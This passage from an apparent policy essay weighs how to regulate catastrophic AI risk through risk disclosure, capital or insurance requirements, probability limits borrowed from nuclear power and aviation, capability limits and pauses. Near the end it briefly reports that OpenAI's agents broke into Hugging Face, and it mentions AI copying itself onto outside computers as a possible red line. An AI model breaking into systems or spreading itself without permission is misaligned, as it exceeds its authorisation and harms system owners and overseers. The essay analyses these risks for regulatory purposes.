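Developers also have less respectable reasons to avoid numbers. A published estimate of a 1% chance of catastrophe would alarm investors and could help accident victims in court, whereas "very low" commits the company to little. Collman and colleagues suspect that these pressures explain much of the reluctance to publish figures. Their essay offers no direct evidence of motive, but the incentive is clear enough that a regulator should not leave the decision entirely to the companies.

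One answer is to let developers give the full assessment to the regulator in confidence and publish a shorter version. The full version could give a range for each major risk, such as one in 1,000 to one in 100,000 a year, with the developer's reasons for it and confidence in it. Confidentiality would make it less risky for developers to be candid, but it would also prevent outsiders from finding mistakes. That matters because much of the expertise lies outside government. The public version should therefore include at least the ranges and the main assumptions, and leave out only details that would help an attacker or reveal trade secrets.

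The American survey suggests keeping both versions short. In one useful practice it identified, insurers send regulators a copy of the report that marks every change since the previous year. AI developers' models change every few months, so a marked copy would let regulators quickly see whether a company had reconsidered its risks for a new model or only replaced the model's name.

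## Requiring AI developers to hold capital or insurance

An insurer's capital backs its contracts with policyholders, but most victims of an AI catastrophe would have no contract with the developer. To get any money, they would have to sue and persuade a court that the developer was legally responsible.

Suppose criminals use an AI model to find a flaw in hospital software and shut down 200 hospitals. Under ordinary negligence law, the hospitals would have to show that the developer was careless, that the attack would not have happened otherwise, and that the developer should pay for someone else's crime. If the court rejects any of these points, the hospitals get nothing from the developer, even if a regulator has made it set aside $20 billion. Before a legislature sets a capital requirement, it therefore needs to decide which harms developers must pay for and what victims have to prove.

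Even a generous liability law has gaps. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that lawsuits work poorly for harms that affect many people slightly, appear years later or have no traceable cause. (Trout works for a company that insures AI, and the paper favours compulsory insurance.)

### The judgment-proof problem

A company's owners can't lose more than the company is worth. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the owners expect to lose only $100 million. Now suppose a safeguard costing $200 million a year would halve the risk. It would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year but save the owners only $50 million, so a developer that cared only about profit wouldn't buy it.

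Trout describes a small effect in the other direction. A firm that goes bankrupt would have lost the money it spent on safety anyway, so safety is cheaper for a firm that might go bankrupt. With a 1% chance of disaster, the discount is about 1%.

The economist Steven Shavell compared two remedies in 2005. Under a minimum asset requirement, only firms with enough money may take part in the activity. If the developer had to have $40 billion at stake, the safeguard would save the developer's owners $200 million a year, just enough to cover its cost. But the rule would also exclude poorer firms whose work was worth the risk.

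Compulsory insurance can let those firms take part, and it works well if the insurer can see how careful each firm is. An insurer covering the full $100 billion could cut the premium by about $500 million a year if the developer bought the safeguard, so the developer would buy it. If the insurer can't tell careful firms from careless ones, the premium is the same whether or not the developer is careful, and the developer has even less reason to take care because the insurer bears the loss (moral hazard). In that case, an asset requirement may be better.

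According to Trout, the choice between asset requirements and insurance may also depend on what the firm can control. Some theory favours asset requirements if a firm mainly affects the probability of harm, and insurance if it mainly affects the size of the harm. AI developers affect both, for example by testing a model before release and keeping the ability to shut it down, so the theory doesn't settle which is better for them. Gabriel Weil, who wants compulsory insurance, would reduce moral hazard by having the cover start only after the developer's own assets have run out.

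There is good evidence that such rules can work for ordinary pollution. Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of Texas oil and gas producers examined a rule that made it harder for them to escape clean-up costs through bankruptcy. About 6% of producers left the market, mostly small ones with worse environmental records, and pollution fell. But regulators can see what a leaking well costs to clean up, and they have data from thousands of wells.

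Trout doubts that the judgment-proof problem is the main reason AI developers neglect catastrophic risks. Companies such as Google and Microsoft could pay $20 billion, and Trout doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would act very differently if their companies had to hold that much cash. The race for market share, overconfidence and competitors' ability to benefit from each other's safety research may matter more. This is plausible, but $20 billion is Trout's estimate of the most that insurers could cover, and AI could cause larger losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) puts the direct health-related losses from COVID-19 in the United States alone at more than $10 trillion, and no developer could pay for an engineered pandemic on that scale.

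### Why a high share price is not capital

A capital requirement might seem unnecessary for leading developers because their market values are so high. According to Trout, investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025, about 75 times its latest annual revenue, although the company had reportedly lost $5 billion the year before.

A developer's market value consists largely of the future profits that investors expect. After a catastrophe, customers might leave and regulators might withdraw the developer's models, so those profits could disappear just when victims needed the money. The developer could still try to sell new shares, but at a much lower price, and investors might not want to buy shares mainly to pay for past harm.

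Victims would also have to compete with other creditors. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Anthropic has $750 billion in computing commitments. Some of its agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand, and failing to meet certain obligations could put it in default on others. In an American bankruptcy, lenders with collateral are paid first, and accident victims generally share what is left with suppliers and other creditors. Suppose a failed developer has $40 billion left after paying the secured lenders, and owes $100 billion to victims and $300 billion to computing suppliers. The victims would receive $10 billion, a tenth of what they are owed.

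A useful capital rule would have to specify where the money is held and who can claim it. For example, the developer could put government bonds in a trust that only victims can draw on. Data centres and shares in other AI companies would be poor substitutes, because their prices would probably fall in the same crisis that led to the claims. Solvency II similarly ranks an insurer's own funds by whether they can absorb losses at any time.

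### A reserve based on revenue

One 2026 proposal adapts bank capital rules to AI and would require developers to hold in reserve a share of their revenue from tokens, the small pieces of text by which they measure and charge for the use of their models. The share rises with a model's capability and falls with the evidence that it is safe. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, according to a report linked in EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), so $30 billion is a realistic annual figure for a leading developer.

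| Type of model | Share of token revenue | Reserve on $30 billion of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, with formal proofs for more than 80% of outputs | 1–3% | $0.3–0.9 billion |
| General, with standard tests and outside attacks on its safeguards | 5–10% | $1.5–3 billion |
| Highly capable, with reasoning that nobody can verify | 20–35% or more | $6–10.5 billion or more |

The proposal would give developers a real incentive. Moving from a 30% requirement to an 8% one would free $6.6 billion for this developer. If its investors want a 12% return and safe bonds pay 4%, holding the reserve costs 8% a year, so the move would save about $530 million annually. Investors would also consider this cost when valuing the company, so they might press it to make its models safer before anything went wrong.

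But the percentages are only illustrative and don't come from an estimate of losses. Revenue is also a poor guide to danger. A model that a developer uses only internally earns no token revenue, so it would need no reserve, however dangerous it was. If a developer halved its prices and sold the same number of tokens, its reserve would halve but the risk would stay the same.

A formal proof can show that code follows a stated rule, but not that it is safe, since an attacker could misuse code that works as intended. The proposal's author accepts this and would add other tests. Large savings would then depend on a model's tier, so developers would have the same reason to choose favourable tests as the German banks had to choose low default probabilities.

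A reserve of this size could cover the damage from a serious cyberattack but only about a tenth of a $100 billion loss. The developer would need outside funding for losses larger than the reserve.

### What insurers are willing to cover

Insurers already cover some AI failures. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It found that some insurers explicitly cover invented answers or a decline in a model's accuracy, but many older policies don't mention AI, so it's unclear whether they would pay. Other insurers are excluding AI. Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording, has written exclusions for generative AI, and the insurer W. R. Berkley has its own. The study relies on public statements, so it can't show how insurers would treat an actual claim.

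Leung and colleagues see the failure of a widely used model as the clearest new problem for insurers. They cite Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, who said insurers might absorb a very large loss at one company but couldn't readily price an AI provider's mistake that hit many customers at once. According to Trout and colleagues, more than 80% of deployments depend on three providers.

Catastrophe cover for the developers themselves is even scarcer. Trout says existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and critical infrastructure failures. After talking to insurers, Trout expects a few might offer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, but most would refuse to go much above $500 million. At 8%, a developer would pay $24 million a year for $300 million of cover. Ignoring expenses, the insurer would break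 even if it had to pay the full amount once every 12 or 13 years. The high price probably reflects insurers' uncertainty about the risk as much as a belief that catastrophes are that frequent.

These limits might rise. The largest liability and property policies for airlines and nuclear operators provide a few billion dollars of cover, and Trout estimates that a single company can assemble at most about $20 billion from several policies. Trout and colleagues, who include staff of insurers and brokers, think that AI cover in the billions is achievable by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. They expect catastrophes costing in the low tens of billions to strain private insurers, and larger ones to be almost entirely uninsurable without government support. American property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion, but they need it for all the other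 risks they cover, such as hurricanes, fires and lawsuits.

Anthropic gave investors a similar warning in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026. EconoTimes reports that the company said one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, quotes the company as saying its policies may not provide "sufficient coverage" for the "scale of harm".

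Companies tend to list every conceivable danger in a prospectus, partly because shareholders can sue over an omission. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages are risk factors. The warning is therefore little evidence that a catastrophe is likely, but it is better evidence about insurance, because the company has experience buying it. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and that the company has promised to compensate some parties for losses without an upper limit.

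### Whether insurers would make developers safer

Supporters of compulsory insurance hope it will help prevent accidents as well as compensate for them. An insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to inspect its customers, charge careless ones more and refuse to cover the worst, so it would in effect become a private regulator.

Nuclear power is the best example in favour of these requirements. The American insurers' pool for nuclear liability employs engineers who inspect each plant, and it adds surcharges to the premiums of plants that do badly. Trout reports that the pool's ratings broadly agree with those of the public regulator. Trout also cites a 1981 study which inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 years of running a reactor. WASH-1400, the government's reactor study, had estimated once in 20,000 years. Later accident data were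 closer to the insurers' estimate, even though they had based it on very few accidents.

The evidence from cyber insurance is less encouraging. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, two legal scholars whose work Trout discusses, found that insurers struggle to judge how secure a particular company is and set premiums largely by its size, industry and other facts that are easy to check. This can be profitable. In 2017, the year of WannaCry and NotPetya, American cyber insurers' losses were only 32.4% of premiums. But premiums that are accurate only for the market as a whole do little to reward safety. If two developers have the same revenue and one is twice as safe, a premium based on revenue is the same for both and gives the less safe one no reason to improve.

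Trout replies that insurers can insist on particular safeguards even if they can't price them, as cyber insurers do when they require a second login step. This works if everyone knows which safeguard is effective. Insurers could reasonably require strong protection for model weights, but nobody knows of an equally reliable way to keep a very capable model under control.

Trout also argues that a crude premium would still discourage developers from deploying AI too widely, because it would rise with the scale of their business. That is probably true, but a government could achieve much the same with a tax, without involving insurers.

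An insurer can also reduce its payouts by helping customers avoid liability. Trout notes that insurers have sometimes encouraged companies to hide information or follow procedures that look good in court. Strict liability, under which victims don't have to prove carelessness, would make these tactics less useful and give insurers more reason to prevent accidents. The hospitals would still have to show that the developer's model caused their losses, but not that the developer was careless.

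### The nuclear model

American nuclear law combines liability, compulsory insurance and government support. Electric companies were reluctant to build reactors without affordable insurance, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Trout and colleagues describe three layers of cover: private insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the rest. After a $20 billion accident, the first two layers would pay about $13.5 billion and the government about $6.5 billion.

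Frontier developers could probably afford something similar. If five companies split a $13 billion layer equally, each would have to contribute $2.6 billion, which is a lot for a young company but manageable for the largest. Each would also have a reason to worry about the others' safety.

In earlier work, Trout proposed making developers' liability for a narrow group of catastrophes strict, exclusive and limited. Exclusive liability means that victims can sue only the developer, so insurers don't have to set aside money for several companies' liability for the same disaster. This would suit a developer that runs its model on its own servers, but it would be much harder to justify if a customer downloaded the model, removed its safeguards and connected it to a power network. Nuclear law makes the reactor's operator liable, and in this case the operator would be the customer.

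The limit on liability makes the risk easier to insure but partly restores the judgment-proof problem. If the law capped liability at $20 billion, a developer would again ignore four-fifths of a $100 billion loss. Trout suggests that a high enough cap would do little harm, because companies probably don't become much more careful as potential losses rise beyond a certain point. This may be right, but the paper gives no direct evidence that it holds for AI developers.

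Weil would instead make developers pay extra damages after a near miss. Suppose an AI agent causes $1 million of damage in an incident that had a 1% chance of becoming a $100 billion catastrophe. A court could order the developer to pay about $1 billion while the developer still had the money. This avoids the problem that damages from an actual catastrophe could exceed a company's assets, but the court would have to estimate the 1% probability, and expert witnesses could easily differ by a factor of ten. Developers would also have a strong reason to hide near misses.

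Experience under Price-Anderson also suggests that private insurance capacity for AI risk may stay limited. The nuclear insurance pool has been profitable for decades, yet its maximum cover, adjusted for inflation, is not substantially higher than in 1957.

### An amount set by the regulator

Outside finance, the United States already requires commercial rocket companies to insure against a rare loss that a regulator calculates. Before a launch, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calculates the maximum probable loss, which is the most damage that the public could reasonably be expected to suffer. It leaves out outcomes with a probability below one in 10 million. The company must buy insurance for that amount or show that it can pay, but the requirement for claims by the public can't exceed $500 million. Under the law, the government pays claims above the insured amount, up to a limit,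 if Congress approves the money.

Suppose the FAA sets the figure at $150 million and a rocket causes $400 million of damage. The insurer would pay the first $150 million, and the government could pay the other $250 million.

The FAA makes the estimate itself instead of relying on the launch company, which has an interest in a low figure. This is the most attractive feature of the system for AI. But the FAA knows the rocket's path, the fuel on board and how many people live below, and it can calculate where debris would fall. No AI regulator could identify outcomes with a probability of one in 10 million. A launch also lasts minutes, whereas a developer may run millions of copies of a model for months.

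An AI regulator could instead choose a scenario and set the amount from its cost. For example, it might estimate that an AI agent disabling a large cloud provider for three days would cause $3 billion in damage to outsiders, and require every developer with a sufficiently capable model to have that much available. Lawyers and insurers could dispute the figure, but they would be arguing about a concrete scenario. This seems more workable than basing each developer's capital requirement on its own estimate of its 99.5% VaR.

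### Mutuals, bonds and government cover

If private insurers won't sell $3 billion of cover, developers could insure each other. Trout recommends requiring only the few leading developers to hold at least $2 billion of cover, only for named catastrophes, with no exclusions for the events that worry people most. The developers would be encouraged to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. If they didn't, the government would force insurers to create a joint pool, which would probably charge more. Trout contrasts this with a broad requirement of about $100 million for many AI companies, under which insurers would mostly cover routine accidents and exclude catastrophes wherever they could.

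A mutual would have advantages. Its members know more about frontier AI than any insurer does, they would share the savings from fewer accidents, and they could lend it their engineers. Trout and colleagues point to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual that has helped American nuclear operators regulate each other. But it mainly covers its members' own losses, such as damage to their plants. Developers might be less strict with each other about harm to other people, especially if stricter rules would delay all their products.

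Insurance also works best when members are unlikely to need money at the same time. According to Ortutay, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could affect Anthropic's own business. If five developers each owed $4 billion after a disaster, they might all have to raise it while investors were abandoning AI. A mutual would therefore need to collect most of the money in advance and invest it outside the AI industry.

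Catastrophe bonds provide the money in advance. Investors might put $1 billion into a trust and receive an extra $100 million a year for taking the risk. If a specified AI disaster happened, the trust would pay the insurer, and the investors would lose some or all of their money. The payout wouldn't depend on the developer's finances, so the bond would solve the judgment-proof problem up to $1 billion. But the cover is expensive because investors have to supply the full amount. Trout and colleagues say that such bonds make up only about 0.5% of the cyber market.

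Some researchers hope that bond prices would also show how likely investors think a catastrophe is. In the example, the extra 10% a year suggests that investors expect to lose less than 10% of their money in an average year. It doesn't show how much less, because they also charge for uncertainty. Developers would know far more about the risk than investors would. The bond market could combine investors' guesses, but someone would still have to study the AI systems.

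The government is the only plausible source of cover for losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and it would probably have to step in after a disaster anyway. Insurers paid about $32.5 billion after the attacks of 11 September 2001, then quickly withdrew terrorism cover or raised its price. At Chicago's O'Hare airport, the premium for each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold, according to Trout. Federal reinsurance of terrorism losses helped bring insurers back to the market.

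A government that expects to cover AI losses should charge developers for that cover beforehand. Trout and colleagues describe the terrorism programme as a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard, whereas the nuclear scheme has earned the government a modest net income. Suppose the government covered AI losses between $20 billion and $120 billion. If the annual probability of a disaster that used up the full $100 billion of cover were 0.3%, a fair annual premium would be $300 million, but at 0.03% it would be $30 million. Officials couldn't show which figure was right. They could still set a high premium, offer discounts for safeguards, and use results from classified tests that private insurers can't see.

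### What the requirements would cost

Keeping $10 billion in safe bonds would cost a developer about $800 million a year, assuming as before that investors want 8 percentage points more than the bonds earn. The developer might otherwise have spent some of that money on safety research. The cost is worth paying if the reserve makes the developer much more careful or if victims are likely to need the money. The cost is harder to defend for a catastrophe so large that $10 billion would make little difference.

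A fixed requirement would also favour rich companies. Google could hold $3 billion easily, but a new competitor might have to spend most of its funding on the reserve. Their advantage would grow if the law accepted pure captives, which are insurers that a company sets up only for itself. Trout expects the largest developers to use them if they can, leaving smaller ones to look for insurance that hardly anyone sells. A captive would also do little to make its owner safer, because the owner controls it.

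A regulator could reduce the burden by linking the required amount to a model's capabilities or to how widely people use it. It shouldn't exempt a company just for being small, since a small company with a very dangerous model is the clearest case of the judgment-proof problem. Some companies would leave the market, as the Texas oil producers did. That may be the right result for the most dangerous work, but it would also leave more of the economy dependent on a few models, which would make losses harder to insure.

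The most serious risk is that people will treat the reserve as permission to release a dangerous model. A developer that has set aside $10 billion may feel that it has paid for that right, and officials may hesitate to stop a company that has met the requirement in full. Trout acknowledges a related worry, that governments will rely on insurers instead of building their own expertise. The people at risk never agreed to accept money in exchange for the danger, and some of them might not survive to claim it. The law should therefore state that holding the required capital or insurance does not entitle a developer to release a model that the regulator considers too dangerous.

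## Limits on the probability of harms too large to compensate

Solvency II, the EU's capital standard for insurers, deliberately allows some of them to fail. It requires each insurer to hold enough capital to be 99.5% certain of not using up its own funds within a year. If each of the roughly 2,500 insurers it covered in 2020 had held exactly that much, about 12 would have used up their own funds in an average year. Most hold more, so failures are rarer. Lawmakers could have required 99.99% certainty, but policyholders would have paid for the extra capital through higher premiums.

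Lawmakers can accept some insurer failures because customers usually survive them. Supervisors try to step in while an insurer still has money, and other insurers can take over its policies. In the United States, state guaranty funds pay much of what a failed insurer owes, up to a limit, and recover the cost from the surviving insurers. Hurricane Andrew bankrupted 11 insurers, but the rest of the industry kept paying claims and began to use better models.

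These arrangements all rely on most of society being unharmed. A guaranty fund could pay the families of people who died in a pandemic, but not the dead themselves, and its contributors might be failing at the same time. After human extinction, nobody would be left to receive compensation or learn from the mistake. Rules for such harms are useful only if they make the harms less likely.

### How annual risks add up

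An event with a constant 0.5% chance of happening each year has about a 5% chance of happening within ten years, 22% within 50 years and 39% within a century. A 22% chance that an insurer fails within 50 years is tolerable, since its customers can move to another insurer. But if human extinction had the same annual chance, a child born this year would have a 22% chance of dying in it before the age of 50.

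Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has personally estimated the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). At a constant rate, that is more than about 1% a year, or over twice the 0.5% in the insurance standard. But the 0.5% is the chance that one company becomes insolvent, so a developer could meet the standard in full without making extinction any less likely.

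The constant rate only serves to compare the figures. Hubinger considers current models low-risk, so most of the danger would come from later ones. Other forecasters give much lower estimates. In the forecasting tournament described earlier, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Spread evenly over the period, these are about 0.04% and 0.005% a year, so the highest of the three estimates is about 200 times the lowest.

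### Risk limits in nuclear power and aviation

Regulators of some dangerous industries directly limit the probability of an accident. Behrens and Özcan compared nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a report for the International Center for Future Generations. They found that government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, and companies must then show that their products are safe enough. The table combines their nuclear figures with British and aviation figures from *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), and adds the insurance standard for comparison.

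| Activity | Event | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU insurance | Loss greater than the required capital | 1 in 200 per year |
| US nuclear power | Damage to the reactor core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
| French nuclear power | Damage to the reactor core | 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year |
| US nuclear power | Large release of radioactivity | 1 in 1 million per reactor-year |
| UK nuclear power | Death | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million |
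| US aviation | Failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion per flight-hour |

Behrens and Özcan present the American nuclear figures as requirements, but *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes them as safety goals, which are weaker.

Regulators set these limits without deriving them from a theory of acceptable risk. In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission compared reactors with everyday dangers and decided that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of dying promptly in an accident. If other accidents kill five in every 10,000 people a year, reactor accidents could add up to five deaths in every 10 million under this limit. The probability of core damage is a more convenient measure because an operator can estimate it without predicting the weather or how quickly people would evacuate.

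The aviation limit came from accident records. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the risk equally among them, which gave a limit of one per billion flight-hours for each. The figure of 100 was a guess, but the limit gave engineers a clear target.

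Nobody can test an airliner for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years. Manufacturers instead test the parts and calculate how likely they are to fail together. Suppose an aircraft can land with any one of three control systems, and each fails once in 1,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three in the same hour is one in a billion. But if a single fault, such as a fire, disables all three once in a million hours, the true risk is about 1,000 times the one-in-a-billion limit. Engineers therefore work hard to keep backup systems separate.

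Nuclear operators similarly model the sequences of failures that could damage a reactor core. According to Behrens and Özcan, the American regulator inspects plants and makes operators update their safety analyses, and French operators must submit periodic safety reviews. Britain relies less on fixed numbers. An operator there writes a safety case listing the hazards and must show that reducing the risk further would cost far more than it was worth.

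Accident records provide a rough check on these calculations. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years. If each reactor had a one in 10,000 chance of core damage per year, about two cores should have been damaged. At least five were: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. This suggests that even an industry with decades of data can underestimate its risk by a factor of two or more. It doesn't prove that the American calculations are wrong, because the reactors operated under different national rules and the three at Fukushima failed together.

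Safety rules have often followed disasters. Behrens and Özcan give the example of the US Congress passing a dam safety law in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam failed. Waiting for an accident is a poor way to make rules for AI, and it cannot work for human extinction because nobody would be left to make them.

### Proposals for AI

Koessler and colleagues would apply the same idea to AI. In one of their examples, the chance of criminals using an AI system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. They don't propose values for X or Y. They think risk limits are more principled than limits on a model's capabilities but harder to evaluate reliably, so they recommend that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which capabilities would push the risk above that level, and base most of its decisions on tests of those capabilities.

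Suppose a company's limit is a rise of 0.1 percentage points in the annual chance of a $10 billion cyberattack. Analysts estimate that chance at 2% without AI, 2.05% with a model that solves half of a set of hacking tasks, and 4% with a model that solves nearly all of them. The first model is within the limit and the second is far over it, so the company might require stronger safeguards once a model solves 60% of the tasks. Testers then only have to count solved tasks, and anyone who disagrees with the 60% threshold can see which estimates it came from.

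*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) tries to derive common limits that regulators could use to compare companies. For misuse, it measures risk by expected harm and separates the harm AI adds from what would happen anyway. It proposes a different approach for AI that automates AI research. It concludes that the evidence on biological weapons is too thin to support a numerical limit. This is a serious gap because an engineered pandemic is one of the main reasons to want a limit.

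In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026), Jason Abaluck proposes using forecasts to trigger regulation. A government or another outside body would build several AI forecasters with read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each would independently estimate the probability of events such as a biological disaster over the next one, three, six and 12 months. Developers would not make the estimates, and the regulator could check the forecasters' record on smaller incidents. But the forecasters would run on frontier models, so they could share the flaws they were looking for.

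Companies have been slow to adopt such limits. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 developers committed to define the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) objects that common phrases such as "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons are not quantified, so nobody can enforce them consistently. The EU's voluntary code asks for "clear and measurable thresholds" for acceptable risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), but developers can meet this with tiers of capability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 0% for fully quantifying the risk the company would tolerate, because it gave no probability for any specific risk.

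### Choosing the number

A limit copied from another industry could allow far too much risk, because how strict it is depends on its unit as well as its number. One catastrophic failure per billion hours is strict for an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year. If a developer's AI agents worked ten billion hours a year, the same limit would allow ten catastrophes annually.

A regulator also has to decide whether a limit applies to a model, a company or the whole industry. If ten developers are each allowed an annual risk of one in 10,000, the total is about one in 1,000, and it grows with every new developer. For extinction, only the total matters, so a regulator would have to divide a fixed amount of risk among the developers, much as aviation regulators divided the risk they allowed among possible failures.

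The limit is harder to choose when the harm is more severe. If a large radioactive release killed 10,000 people, the American figure of one in a million would allow 0.01 expected deaths per reactor each year. Applying the same standard to the deaths of eight billion people gives a limit of about one in 800 billion a year, which no developer could show it met. Someone who expects AI to save a million lives a year could argue for a limit of one in 8,000, at which expected deaths would equal lives saved. That argument gives no weight to future generations, or to people who never agreed to the gamble. The two limits differ by a factor of 100 million because they rest on different moral judgements, so elected lawmakers should set the limit, not developers or forecasters.

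People may still be able to agree that some risks are too high. Few would accept a 1% annual chance of extinction in return for faster economic growth. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.005% a year is 50 times the American figure for a large radioactive release from one reactor. That estimate covers the whole AI industry, however, and is about half the total for 100 reactors. But a large release would kill far fewer people.

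### Objections to a numerical limit

Critics doubt that anyone could tell whether a developer had met the limit. An OECD article on discussions around the 2025 AI Action Summit, also called *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, tells readers to "beware the analogy" with nuclear power and aviation. The doubt is justified, since estimates of catastrophic risk from AI often differ by factors of 100 or more. Engineers assessing a reactor, by contrast, have a fixed design and long records of how pumps and valves fail.

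A limit can still be useful when estimates of the probability vary widely, but the rule has to say how to treat the uncertainty. Suppose the limit is one in 10,000 a year and credible estimates run from one in a million to one in 1,000. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about one in 32,000, which is within the limit. If every order of magnitude in the range is equally likely, the average is about one in 7,000, which exceeds the limit because the highest estimates dominate the average. The top of the range exceeds the limit by a factor of ten. For an irreversible harm, the average seems the least the rule should use, and there is a good case for a value closer to the top. Under either choice, the developer in this example would have to produce better evidence before it could go ahead.

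A drawback of this approach is that the rule becomes a ban, whatever the developer does, if a few pessimistic experts can always raise the top of the range above the limit. A regulator should say so openly if it wants a ban. Otherwise, it would need to choose the experts in advance and state what evidence would change its decision.

Another objection is that a number looks more certain than it is. An official who reads "one in 20,000" may forget that it came from a handful of guesses. Publishing a range would help, and Collman and colleagues point out that NASA often publishes both its estimate of the probability of catastrophic failure and the level at which it would stop. Another answer is to set thresholds far apart, as Britain does for nuclear plants. There is a hundredfold gap between unacceptable and broadly acceptable risk, and within it the operator must keep making improvements that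 are worth their cost. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of two would rarely move a plant across that gap.

The British approach also helps with the worry that companies will treat a limit as permission. If the limit is one in 10,000, a developer whose risk is one in 11,000 has little reason to spend money on becoming safer unless it also has a duty to reduce the risk further where the cost is reasonable. The law could also let a regulator stop a model whose risk is below the limit, for instance if the developer's monitoring has failed.

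Developers would also have an incentive to produce low estimates. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) warns that AI companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold. The German banks underestimated their risks when the reward was a modest saving in capital. A developer that could lose the right to release its best model would have a much stronger motive, so it should not produce the estimate that determines whether the model can be released.

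Together, these objections are strong enough that a regulator shouldn't rely on a probability limit alone, but they don't justify leaving acceptable risk undefined. A company that releases a model has judged the remaining risk acceptable, and unless it writes down a figure, outsiders have nothing to dispute.

### Capability limits, safety cases and pauses

A limit on capability can be applied without estimating a probability at the time of the decision. A regulator could forbid the release of any model that helps a novice complete most steps of making a pathogen unless the developer has specified safeguards. Testers can check within weeks whether a model gives that much help. But the limit covers only dangers that someone has thought of, and it ignores how many people use the model. It can also become too strict if society gets better at stopping the harm, for example by screening orders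 for synthetic DNA.

Safety cases are more flexible, because the developer has to argue that a particular system is safe in a particular use and can include evidence that no standard test would capture. They also leave more to the reviewer's judgement. Without a numerical limit, the same argument can persuade one reviewer and not another, and a developer can usually hire more people to write the case than a regulator can hire to criticise it. A safety case would work better with a risk limit, because both sides would then know what the developer has to show.

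*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* compares proposed red lines for AI to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which treat some risks as intolerable whatever their probability. Red lines work best when people can recognise the forbidden act. A government could ban an AI system that copies itself onto outside computers without permission, but a ban on "dangerous AI" would bring back the arguments about probability.

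A precautionary pause is useful when new evidence suddenly points to greater risk and nobody yet knows how much greater. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". The company later paused training and testing of its most capable models for part of September. These pauses show that a leading developer can stop briefly, but OpenAI itself decided when to stop and restart. A regulator could set the conditions for both in advance.

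### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's reply

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

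As a yardstick, Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, which Pachocki had put forward eight days earlier. It measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ )

Here N is the number of tokens in the text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it one in two has a perplexity of 2. Lower is better. Researchers often use its logarithm, called the loss. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that progress in prediction therefore shows where AI is heading.

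The measure has advantages for a regulator. It is a single continuous number, and it can still distinguish between models that answer every question on a benchmark correctly. It also reflects improvements in training methods, which a limit on computing power would miss. OpenAI published its own figures even though they help competitors.

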